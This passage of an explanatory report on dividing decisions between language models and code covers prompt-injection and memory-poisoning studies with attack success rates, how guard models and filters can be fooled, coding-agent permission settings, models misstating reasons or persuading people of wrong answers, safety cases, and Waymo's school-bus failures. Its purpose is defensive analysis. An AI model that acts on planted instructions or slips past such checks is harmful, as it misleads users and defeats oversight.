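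The repair splits each message between agents into instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and never with the repair. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, separate CaMeL agents solved 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than undefended ones on average, and 13.4 points fewer with the two strongest models. The repair lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the strongest two. All these tests ran without data policies, which caused most of the loss in the banking tests, so a full system would probably solve even fewer tasks.

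Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose the most from separation, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In Foerster and colleagues' version, the privileged model must write the whole plan without seeing the screen, including what to do if a window fails to open or a notice appears. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

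### How memory makes one exposure last

In *memory poisoning*, an agent saves planted text to its external memory as a fact or a preference and may act on it weeks later, after the original document is gone. Without external memory, the text could affect the agent only while it was in the input. Memory poisoning does more lasting damage than an ordinary memory error because an attacker chose the content and the agent may copy it into new notes as it works.

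*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked one planted item through five memory systems. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna saw the item once, in a tool's output, and then carried on with other tasks. The table shows how often later tasks retrieved the item and how often the agent did what the attacker wanted. The last column gives results for attacks that another model had adapted to each memory system.

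| Memory system | Retrieved the item | Did what the attacker wanted | The same, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The systems differ mainly in what they do with text after reading it. Graphiti, the software behind Zep, almost always stored the item, but it answers searches with short facts about how things are related, and these often left out the harmful part. Mem0 failed to store the item about two times in five, probably because it keeps only extracted facts. This loss of detail gives Mem0 some protection against hostile text, but it also makes Mem0 answer questions badly.

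The attack affects fewer tasks when the memory is fuller. When each memory store already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks came from several areas of work, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But the tasks came in long sequences, and with Memora the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of them.

An agent that writes to memory more freely is easier to poison. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. Averaged across attack types, Hermes stored the planted content in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session 64.7% of the time in Hermes and 17.4% in OpenClaw. Across both steps, about 43% of attacks on Hermes had a lasting effect, compared with about 5% on OpenClaw. Hermes loads its memory into every session,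 while OpenClaw reads from memory only when it searches it. Since the model was the same, the difference comes from the surrounding code and prompts, which a developer can change.

Prompt-injection filters help only partly. The best one Dash and colleagues tried caught 67.7% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught only 42.5% of the attacks that looked like ordinary facts, and adapting it to memory attacks didn't help.

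*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of defences on ten models and three types of memory. With no defence, poisoned memories produced the attacker's intended answer 62.6% of the time on average. GPT-5, at 66.9%, did no better than much smaller models. Checking each new record for consistency before storing it cut the average to 20.1%, and adding two other defences cut it to 10.7%. Accuracy on clean tasks fell only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

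With the consistency check in place, attacks that used a single, openly harmful record succeeded only 4.8% of the time. The rate rose to between 22% and 28% when the harm depended on several records or on a later situation, because each record looked harmless when the system stored it. Systems that check records when storing them therefore need to check them again when using them.

Origin labels could supply that second check, since a record's source stays the same however innocent its content looks. Saving to memory is like a handover between two agents. If the store keeps the text but drops the label, the agent will later treat text from an outside source as its own knowledge. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, but none of the three studies tested a memory with CaMeL's strict rules. The closest defence Gao and colleagues tried was ranking records by the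 reliability of their source, which lowered the rate only to 52.4%. Ranking makes a doubtful record less likely to reach the model, whereas a policy would stop that record from triggering a payment.

At the refund desk, the gate's date check stops a planted note about a promised refund from triggering the payment. The note could still persuade an employee to approve it. Labelling the note with its source, such as "written by the customer", would give staff a reason to check.

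## Which decisions should be taken from the model?

Handling one refund request involves several decisions. The assistant has to work out what the customer wants, find the order, apply the 30-day limit, judge whether she broke the machine herself, and write a reply. A designer can assign some of these to code and leave others to the model.

### Five divisions of labour

For any decision, the model can have full authority, none, or something in between. The table shows five ways to handle the coffee-machine request.

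| Division | What the model does | What code does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | Reads the rules and the message, then pays, refuses or hands over | Carries out the output | The model pays a late refund |
| Model decides within limits | The same | Blocks payment after 30 days | The model refuses outright instead of handing over |
| Model proposes, code selects | Suggests actions and estimates how likely the customer's story is | Scores the allowed actions and picks one | A bad estimate wins the wrong action |
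| Model extracts facts | Reports the order number and the fault | Looks up the date and applies the rule | The model reports another customer's order |
| Model explains | Words the reply | Decides from a web form and the order record | The reply gives a false reason |

A limit blocks only forbidden actions. If the model wrongly refuses a customer who asks on day 12, no gate blocks the refusal, because refusing breaks no rule. Taking decisions from the model can also lose information, because code that decides from a web form can't use anything the form has no field for, such as a promise from staff.

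One system can use several of these divisions at once, so the choice applies to each decision rather than to the whole assistant. Rasa's assistant mostly extracts facts, while in Sun's retrieval test the model supplied a probability and the system compared it with a threshold to make the decision.

### Five criteria for choosing

Code can take over a decision only if somebody can write the rule for it. Checking the 30-day limit takes one line of code, but nobody has a rule for deciding whether "it makes a funny noise now" is a complaint or a question.

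The system must also be able to observe the rule's inputs. "No refund if the customer broke it" is easy to write, but no record shows whether she dropped the machine. Code would have to rely on a guess from her message or a photograph, so the rule would still depend on a judgement about its input.

Errors differ in how much harm they do and how easily the shop can undo them. An unnecessary handover wastes a few minutes of staff time, whereas a wrong payment costs the shop $240 that it may never recover. When errors do little harm, a rule may not be worth maintaining even if someone could write it.

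Some customers may also gain by deceiving the system, for example when they ask for money rather than opening hours. Average accuracy means little in that case, because dishonest customers will look for messages that work. They can exploit explicit rules too. If the shop refunds anything under $50 without a receipt, a customer who learns this can claim $49 every week. The shop can protect itself by using information that customers don't control, such as its own delivery records.

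Finally, the shop may owe the customer its reasons. It can state them reliably only if it knows what determined the outcome.

| Decision | Rule can be written | Inputs on record | Cost of an error | Gain from deceiving | Reasons owed | Best placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the order within 30 days? | Yes | Yes | $240 | High | Yes | Code |
| Does she want a refund or a repair? | No | No | One more question | Low | No | Model |
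| Did she break the machine? | Partly | No | $240 | High | Yes | Staff |

Staff should make the decision in the third row, because code cannot make it and a mistake matters too much to leave it to a model that the customer can mislead. Staff can be misled too, but they can inspect the machine and answer for the result.

### A legal duty to give reasons

If the shop also lent customers money to buy its machines, American law would require it to explain refusals. Regulation B, published with official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal policy or a failing score is not enough. According to the commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out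 any principal factor.

The commentary also gives a method for finding the principal reasons when a scoring formula made the decision. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the figures are:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 4 | 12 | −8 |
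| Income | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Payment history | 22 | 21 | +1 |

The principal reasons are length of residence and income, and code can find them by subtraction. The notice may say "length of residence" without explaining why it counted against the applicant.

If a language model had made the decision alone, the lender would have no such table. It could ask the model for its reasons, but the answer would be newly generated text, not a record of the calculation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own decisions help to predict how they will behave, although some are highly misleading. A duty to name the factors actually considered requires more reliable explanations than these.

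The duty to give reasons also applies to mixed systems. If an application falls into a "gray band" between passing and failing, and the lender refuses it after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. The commentary was written with a human assessor in mind. A lender that used a language model for the further assessment would face the problem of not knowing the model's reasons.

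A company that makes decisions with explicit code may still have to explain them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU, concerns an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the customer can understand, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result. This is easy with an explicit rule, because code can run it again with other values. For example, the machine in order A173 would have qualified for an automatic refund if the customer had asked 11 days earlier.

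### Who holds authority in coding agents

Coding agents, which edit files and run programs, have settings that let users choose how much to delegate. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured what those settings change in three products. They listed 599 consequential outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, they worked out the smallest group that could cause it, drawn from the agent, the user and any model that reviews requests.

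| Product and setting | Outcomes possible | Assistant can act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Approve for me | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 545 |

Even when OpenAI's Codex asks for approval, its assistant can bring about 53% of the outcomes alone. Full Access adds only two outcomes, but it no longer requires a second participant for any of the others. In the "Approve for me" setting, the second participant is another language model, so all 597 outcomes can happen without a person. The reviewing model can also bring about 134 of them by itself.

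The names of the settings are a poor guide to what the assistant can do. OpenCode's Plan setting removes the normal file-editing tool but leaves the command line, through which the assistant can make the same changes. The Plan setting in Google's Gemini CLI removes both, leaving only 76 possible outcomes.

The count covers what could happen under each setting, not how often it does, and it weights trivial and disastrous outcomes equally. It also includes a user who approves everything as a full second participant. Chen and colleagues note that people accept most permission requests, so the assistant's real share of decisions is probably higher.

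### Rules first, then a model

Permission settings divide decisions by type of action. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, divide them by difficulty instead. Their system checks an agent's actions for signs of prompt injection in up to three steps:

1. A classifier looks at the sequence of tools used and at where each value came from, such as the user's request or an email. It does not interpret the text. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as ambiguous.
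2. For ambiguous actions, code checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action if the values are on the list and came from trusted sources.
3. A language model judges whatever remains by comparing the action with the user's request.

Sequeira and colleagues built two versions of the classifier. One combines 11 hand-written tests into rules, and the other learned its criteria from thousands of recorded runs.

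| | Rule-based classifier | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Actions decided by the classifier | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Actions decided by the allowlist | 15.0% | 0.8% |
| Actions decided by the model judge | 31.0% | 3.1% |
| Legitimate runs allowed | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Attacks blocked | 95.3% | 96.8% |

With hand-written rules, code settled about two-thirds of the actions. Some of that share is less reassuring because the rule-based classifier allows any action that matches none of its rules. A payment gate normally refuses any action that no rule permits.

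The learned classifier needs the judge far less often and gives repeatable answers, but nobody can read its criteria the way a manager can read a 30-day limit. It also needs enough examples. On a smaller set of tasks from two public benchmarks, it allowed 69.1% of legitimate runs, compared with 87.1% for the hand-written rules.

Rules made the system faster, cutting the average delay from 2.4 seconds per run to 0.07 with the learned classifier. The results don't show that rules made it much more accurate, because the model judge alone allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. Rules did make the system less dependent on the judge's instructions. With an untuned prompt, the same judge allowed 82.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks. The test reused standard attacks, and attackers who wrote text to fool the judge would probably do better.

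### A correct rule with the wrong facts

Agent-Sentry's classifier shares a weakness with many hybrid systems because it relies on the agent's own model to label the source of each value, and code can catch only some of the false labels.

Small error rates add up. If a refund rule needs four facts and the model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time, all four are right only 92% of the time ($0.98^4$), assuming independent errors. If the model extracts only the order number and the database supplies the other three, all four are right 98% of the time.

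Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turns industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew and for compliance records. In the first version, one model call read the whole log and wrote the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, a standard data format that other programs can read, but none met the data contract, the list of sections those programs need. The model left out required sections or filled them with empty lists, and a crew reading such a summary could easily conclude that nothing had happened.

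The developers then checked whether each summary field's exact value already existed in the log. Over half did, including times, severity levels and operators' descriptions, so code now copies them. The model answers narrower questions, such as what type of event an entry describes or whether a problem was still active. Code uses the entry's number to attach each answer to the original entry, and if the model returns a different value for a copied field, the code keeps the original.

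This raised the share of summaries that met the contract from 0% to only 47%. All the failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. In some of them, the model had correctly found nothing to put in a section, but the code wrote "nothing to report" only if it had records to confirm this, and otherwise left the section blank. Once the developers made the code state what it had looked for and not found, compliance rose to 73% and then 100%.

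The test used 15 synthetic logs, and the contract covers only whether the content is present, so a summary could meet it and still classify an event wrongly. The omissions still matter for decisions. Suppose the shop's rule is never to refund the same order twice, and the model leaves an earlier refund out of its extract. If the code reads the missing value as zero, it will refund the order again even though the rule is correct. The code should treat a missing value as unknown and stop.

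### When the model only explains

A refused applicant may have only the explanation to go on when deciding whether to object. Having the model write only the explanation may therefore be less safe than it looks, even though the decision is already final.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested whether language models describe another algorithm's decisions accurately. The algorithm refused loans, promotions and law-school places, and assigned students to remedial classes. For each of 400 such cases, the researchers calculated how strongly each factor had influenced the result and in which direction. They included the three strongest factors and their figures in the prompt, so the models were given the correct answer.

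| Model | Factors described with the right direction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% |

If each letter has three factors and errors are independent, even the best model would get at least one direction wrong in about 4% of letters, and GPT-4o-mini would in nearly two-thirds.

Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, in which a factor that helped the applicant appears as a reason for the refusal. In the loan data, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. This is counterintuitive, and GPT-4o-mini never described it correctly. When all the strongest factors favoured a student, two models described a problem that did not exist, writing that students with no failed classes had "faced challenges in the past".

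These errors affected some groups more than others. GPT-4o-mini usually presented one to five years of work experience as a drawback, although that experience helped every employee who had it. More women than men had that much experience, so the model correctly said whether the most important factor helped or hurt for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most accurate models showed no such gap. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given law-school applicants' race, it more often used part of the word limit to assure non-white applicants that race had played no role, which left less room to explain their results.

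A better model solves much of the accuracy problem, and code can solve the rest by inserting the reasons into a fixed template. If a lender wants freer wording, it needs a separate check that the text matches the calculated factors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) recommends such a check after a credit-risk system built in the usual way failed a minimal test of accuracy. It adds that a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong table because readers prefer narratives.

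Whether fluent explanations make people trust wrong answers is less settled than that remark implies. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people science and maths problems too hard for them to solve, each with an AI's answer, half of which were wrong. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

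| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it is right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument and the full reasoning made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but the increase was larger for right answers. The paper calls such explanations persuasive but not informative, which is too strong for these numbers. With 25 people in each group, the small differences may be due to chance. Acceptance of wrong answers fell most, by about six points, when people saw arguments on both sides.

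Deliberate persuasion works better. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had a model write explanations designed to make wrong answers convincing. The study's participants, over 200 people, trusted those answers almost as much as correct ones, especially when the text imitated an expert, with citations and a neutral tone. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models written accounts of an energy forecast and found that the accounts raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy. Because the readers were not human, this is weak evidence about people.

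A shop that shows staff the model's case for a refund should therefore also show the case against it, next to the order record.

### Judgements to leave with the model

Some decisions depend on context that no fixed rule captures. In Agent-Sentry's tests, some users ask an email agent to write to a colleague called Lily. In other runs, the user asks it to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells it to email Lily instead. An allowlist must either include her address and let the attack through, or leave it out and block the legitimate requests. Progent, a defence built on such lists, blocked 97.7% of attacks in this test but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs. A model can read the request and check whether the user asked for an email.

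Stricter separation blocks even more legitimate work. On the public benchmark tasks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs, while Agent-Sentry with hand-written rules blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. Accepting about six more successful attacks in every hundred to allow more legitimate runs may be reasonable for an assistant that drafts emails, but it could be far too risky for one that moves money.

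More detailed rules do not always remove the need for judgement. "Refund faulty machines" requires somebody to decide what counts as faulty, and a longer definition introduces new terms that also need interpreting. Translating a request into a formal language requires judgement too. A model that interprets the words and logs its answer is easier to correct than a keyword rule that misreads customers in the same way every time.

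Designers should plan for the limits of the model's judgement. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", Agent-Sentry's judge checks whether the account number comes from the bill or from a sentence giving instructions. A forged invoice with no such sentence can pass, and Sequeira and colleagues accept that their system cannot reliably stop one.

The safest use of the model's judgement is to choose between acceptable actions. When a customer writes on day 41 that she was in hospital for a month, the model can decide whether to ask for a photograph, suggest a repair or mark her case as urgent for staff. The payment tool stays locked whichever it chooses, and a bad choice makes her wait longer than she should.

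## How is a safety case for such a system built?

A shop that locks the payment tool and leaves other judgements to the model may still have to convince its bank or insurer that the arrangement is safe. Engineers do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

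### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that should be true of the system, such as "the assistant never pays a refund on an order more than 30 days old". The *evidence* might be a test in which the shop submitted 500 late requests and the assistant paid none. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Here it would have to show that the tests ran on the same code as the live system and that no payment can avoid that code. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety case for leaving out the argument and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a model posed no risk of new cyberattacks.

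Developers break a large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies this method to self-driving trucks. The company wrote separate cases for trucks with and without a human operator on board, because claims about the operator's training do not apply when there is no operator. A safety case therefore includes its *scope*, the conditions under which the argument holds. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise.

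A safety case can also give false confidence. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely approve what a company has already decided to do. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers are moving toward this by building a model first and then arguing that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because none crashed during testing. The shop should therefore start its safety case before writing the gate, and revise it whenever the rules, records or model change.

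### A simple component that can overrule a complex one

A hybrid system's safety case can borrow from *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, trusted component monitors a complex, untrusted one and overrides it when necessary. The best-known version is the *Simplex architecture*. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008) summarises as a way to combine two algorithms to keep the safety of one and gain the features of the other.

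Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the approach with a sorting task. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to prove correct, but a slow one has a proof. The system runs the fast program but only lets it rearrange the list, not add, delete or change items. A short checker then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the system runs the slow program instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program only guesses at the order.

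Aircraft need a different test. Software checks whether the aircraft would still be recoverable after a steering command, because it often can't determine whether the command itself is correct. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes four components: a primary controller, a monitor that detects danger, a backup controller, and decision logic that chooses between the two controllers' outputs. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The untrusted primary controller can be a neural network or a human pilot.

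Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex component do not corrupt the simple one, that the simple one acts in time, and that it works despite the faults they have planned for. Engineers usually also prove in advance that the simple component, which serves as the backup, is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs, so even the backup can be a neural network. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

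At the refund desk, the model is the primary controller, the action gate monitors and decides, and handing the case to staff is the backup. The shop has an easier job than an aircraft designer because a refund can wait until tomorrow, but the gate still has to act before the money goes out.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a gate of this kind can enforce rules that something must never happen, but not rules that something must eventually happen. One example of the second kind is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows the payment, it can't guarantee that the confirmation will follow. If it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent the confirmation. A safety case can therefore cite the gate to show that the assistant never pays a late refund, but not that every eligible customer receives a refund.

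### The argument for the refund assistant

The shop's main claim might be that, when handling refund requests, the assistant causes no more than a stated amount of harm per year. The argument has five premises:

1. Every consequential action passes the gate.
2. The gate implements its rules.
3. The facts it checks are correct.
4. The rules cover the harms.
5. The shop deals separately with harm done through words alone.

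If the first four are true, no harmful action takes effect, whatever the model proposes. The fifth is necessary because a reply can mislead a customer even when the payment tool is locked.

| Premise | Evidence needed | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the gate | A list of all tools, logins and payment routes, and attempts to pay without the gate | An old script can still issue vouchers |
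| The gate implements its rules | Code review, tests on both sides of each limit, or a formal proof | The code counts days from dispatch, not delivery |
| The facts are correct | Comparison of the shop's records with an outside source, such as the courier's | The courier scanned a parcel two weeks late |
| The rules cover the harms | Analysis of possible harms, past incidents, and outsiders looking for gaps | No rule stops a refund to a stranger's card |
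| Words are handled separately | Fixed templates, or a measured error rate for free replies | The reply promises a refund |

The evidence for the first two premises can be close to conclusive, because the shop has few payment routes and the gate is a short program. The first premise includes Sha's protection requirement, so the model must not be able to edit the gate's code or the records the gate reads.

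The shop needs to keep renewing its evidence for the third premise, because delivery dates that were accurate in March may be wrong by June. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* calls for evidence about the product and also for process evidence, such as internal audits showing that the company follows its own procedures. For the shop, a comparison of its delivery dates with the courier's records is product evidence, and a log showing that someone repeats it every month is process evidence.

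Some facts, such as whether a machine is faulty, aren't on record and have to be judged. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes to cloud systems and states that the gate enforces only the procedure, while judgements about meaning remain probabilistic. When a rule depends on such a judgement, the safety case needs a measured error rate for the judge.

Nobody can prove the fourth premise. Aurora divides driving situations by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck handles them safely. Icy roads are known to be unsafe, so the trucks stay off them. Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. A team might never have considered, for example, meeting another truck carrying windmill blades. Engineers look for these dangers through brainstorming, simulation and road tests, but some always remain.

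*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone cannot establish that language-model agents are safe, because the list of their possible failures is open-ended. This is more of a problem for an agent that can run any command than for one whose only powerful tool accepts an order number and an amount, because a list of the harms a narrower tool can cause is more likely to be nearly complete.

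### How many forbidden actions get through?

Suppose a large retailer's assistants propose 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 (2%) are forbidden. Every action goes through the gate, and the gate's code has no bugs, so the first two premises hold.

| Weakness | Share of forbidden proposals affected | Let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs | 1% | 2 |
| Missing rules | 5% | 10 |
| Wrong inputs, ten times likelier in forbidden cases | 10% | 20 |

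(This assumes that each wrong input makes a forbidden action look permitted.)

With the first two weaknesses, the gate lets through about 12 of the 200. If each were a $240 refund, the retailer would lose about a million dollars a year. More tests of the gate's code would not help, because the code is already correct.

The third row matters because a company will probably measure its error rate on ordinary records. If 1% of all delivery dates are wrong, the share may be higher among the forbidden proposals, because the model reads the same records as the gate and a wrong date can cause errors in both.

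A second safeguard adds little when it relies on the same facts as the first. Suppose 10,000 refund requests are too late, but the record shows a wrong, more recent date for 100 of them. For the 9,900 with the right date, a good model proposes a refund only 2% of the time, and the gate blocks all 198 of these forbidden proposals. For the 100 with a wrong date, the record gives no reason to refuse, so the model proposes a refund every time and the gate lets them all through. These make up 34% of the 298 forbidden proposals. A better model would reduce the 198 but not the 100, so a larger share of the remaining forbidden proposals would pass.

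Dishonest customers strengthen the link, because a customer who wants a late refund has a reason to quote another person's order number, while one who qualifies does not.

Missing rules account for 10 of the first 12 failures, and they are harder to find than wrong dates. Staff can check a sample to estimate how often dates are wrong, but the 5% in the table is a guess about cases that nobody has listed, and tests written from the existing rules will not reveal those cases. The gate also fails every time a missing rule would have applied. For example, if it never compares the card receiving a refund with the card that paid, a customer who discovers this can exploit it until someone adds the rule.

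### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the retailer tests 3,000 proposals and no forbidden action gets through. If each proposal fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

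Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a certain complication. The rule puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 0.1%. At 10,000 proposals a day, that still allows for ten failures a day. A system that lets two forbidden actions through each day would pass such a test 55% of the time.

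The bound on the failure rate depends on how many forbidden proposals are tested. Among 3,000 ordinary proposals, only about 60 are forbidden, and stopping all 60 gives an upper bound of 5% on the share of forbidden proposals that get through. If the retailer instead tested 3,000 forbidden proposals, typical of those it receives, and stopped them all, the bound would be 0.1%. With 200 forbidden proposals a day, that would be an average of at most one failure every five days.

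O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. Three thousand rewordings of one request are not 3,000 independent trials, and a software update can change the probability of failure.

A deliberate attack breaks the assumption completely. If one message in 10,000 makes the system fail, a random test of 3,000 will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Ray shows that a judge's error rate on ordinary data doesn't carry over to an attacker who can reword the judge's input. The retailer needs attack tests by people who adapt to its defences, and preferably an argument that doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed, such as one based on CaMeL's rules about where data came from.

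Ray finds that, even without an attacker, old logs of an agent running without a gate may not predict what it will do with one, because the agent proposes something else when the gate blocks an action.

### A deployed example: Waymo and school buses

Some cars already combine a machine-learned driving system with a separate safety system. NVIDIA supplies both for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a "classical" safety system runs alongside the AI system that drives. The robotaxi company Waymo has a similar design, and American regulators have documented its failures in enough detail to test the premises of the safety case.

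In Waymo's cars, a learned model proposes a path and a separate onboard layer checks it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This is close to the shop's argument, because the check is meant to stop a dangerous plan from reaching the car's controls, whatever the learned model proposes.

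According to Waymo, every path goes through the layer, so the first premise holds. The second premise is harder to establish than it is for the shop's gate, because the layer is based on AI. Nobody can read a few lines of code to confirm that it implements the traffic laws, so Waymo has to rely much more on testing.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped correctly and then drove off too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes this to an August 2025 change in how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking the bus it had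 stopped for, and the car moved on to get out of the way.

Both aims were sensible, but the software gave the wrong one priority. The fourth premise failed because the rules did not cover a conflict between the two aims. The third premise failed too, because the mistaken prediction was a wrong input. The feature had caused no such trouble before the update, which shows how a change to one component can expose a gap elsewhere. No collisions occurred, but police issued 12 citations, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

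A second failure followed on January 12, 2026, after the update. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children. It sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

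The third premise clearly failed here. Even a validation layer that encoded the law perfectly would have approved the plan if it took the assistant's answer as fact. Neither government report mentions the layer, so it is not publicly known whether it approved these plans or did not check for school buses at all. A rule based on the car's own cameras might have helped, but only if the cameras recognised the signals, and the car's question to the assistant suggests that recognition was uncertain. Bagnell's *AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same point about Aurora's trucks, whose rule against leaving the roadway works only if the software has a meaningful notion of "roadway".

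Two months before the Austin incident, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme against industry best practice. The audit is evidence about how Waymo runs these programmes, so one wrong answer doesn't discredit it. But supporting the premise also required a measured error rate for the assistants' answers about school buses.

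On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but applying the 3/n rule requires the number of buses the cars met, and the period includes the summer holidays. Citations also undercount violations. For example, the first known case of the defect, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

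Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls an argument comparative if it infers safety from a comparison with another system, here human drivers. Such an argument can justify having the cars on the road, but a company that also claims they obey a particular rule needs separate evidence for that.

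When a premise fails, a developer can narrow the scope of the case until the repair is shown to work. Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to suspend operations. The shop could decide in advance, for example, that if a monthly check finds more than one delivery date in a thousand is wrong, every refund will need staff approval until the records are fixed.

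## Would separation make far more capable AI safer?

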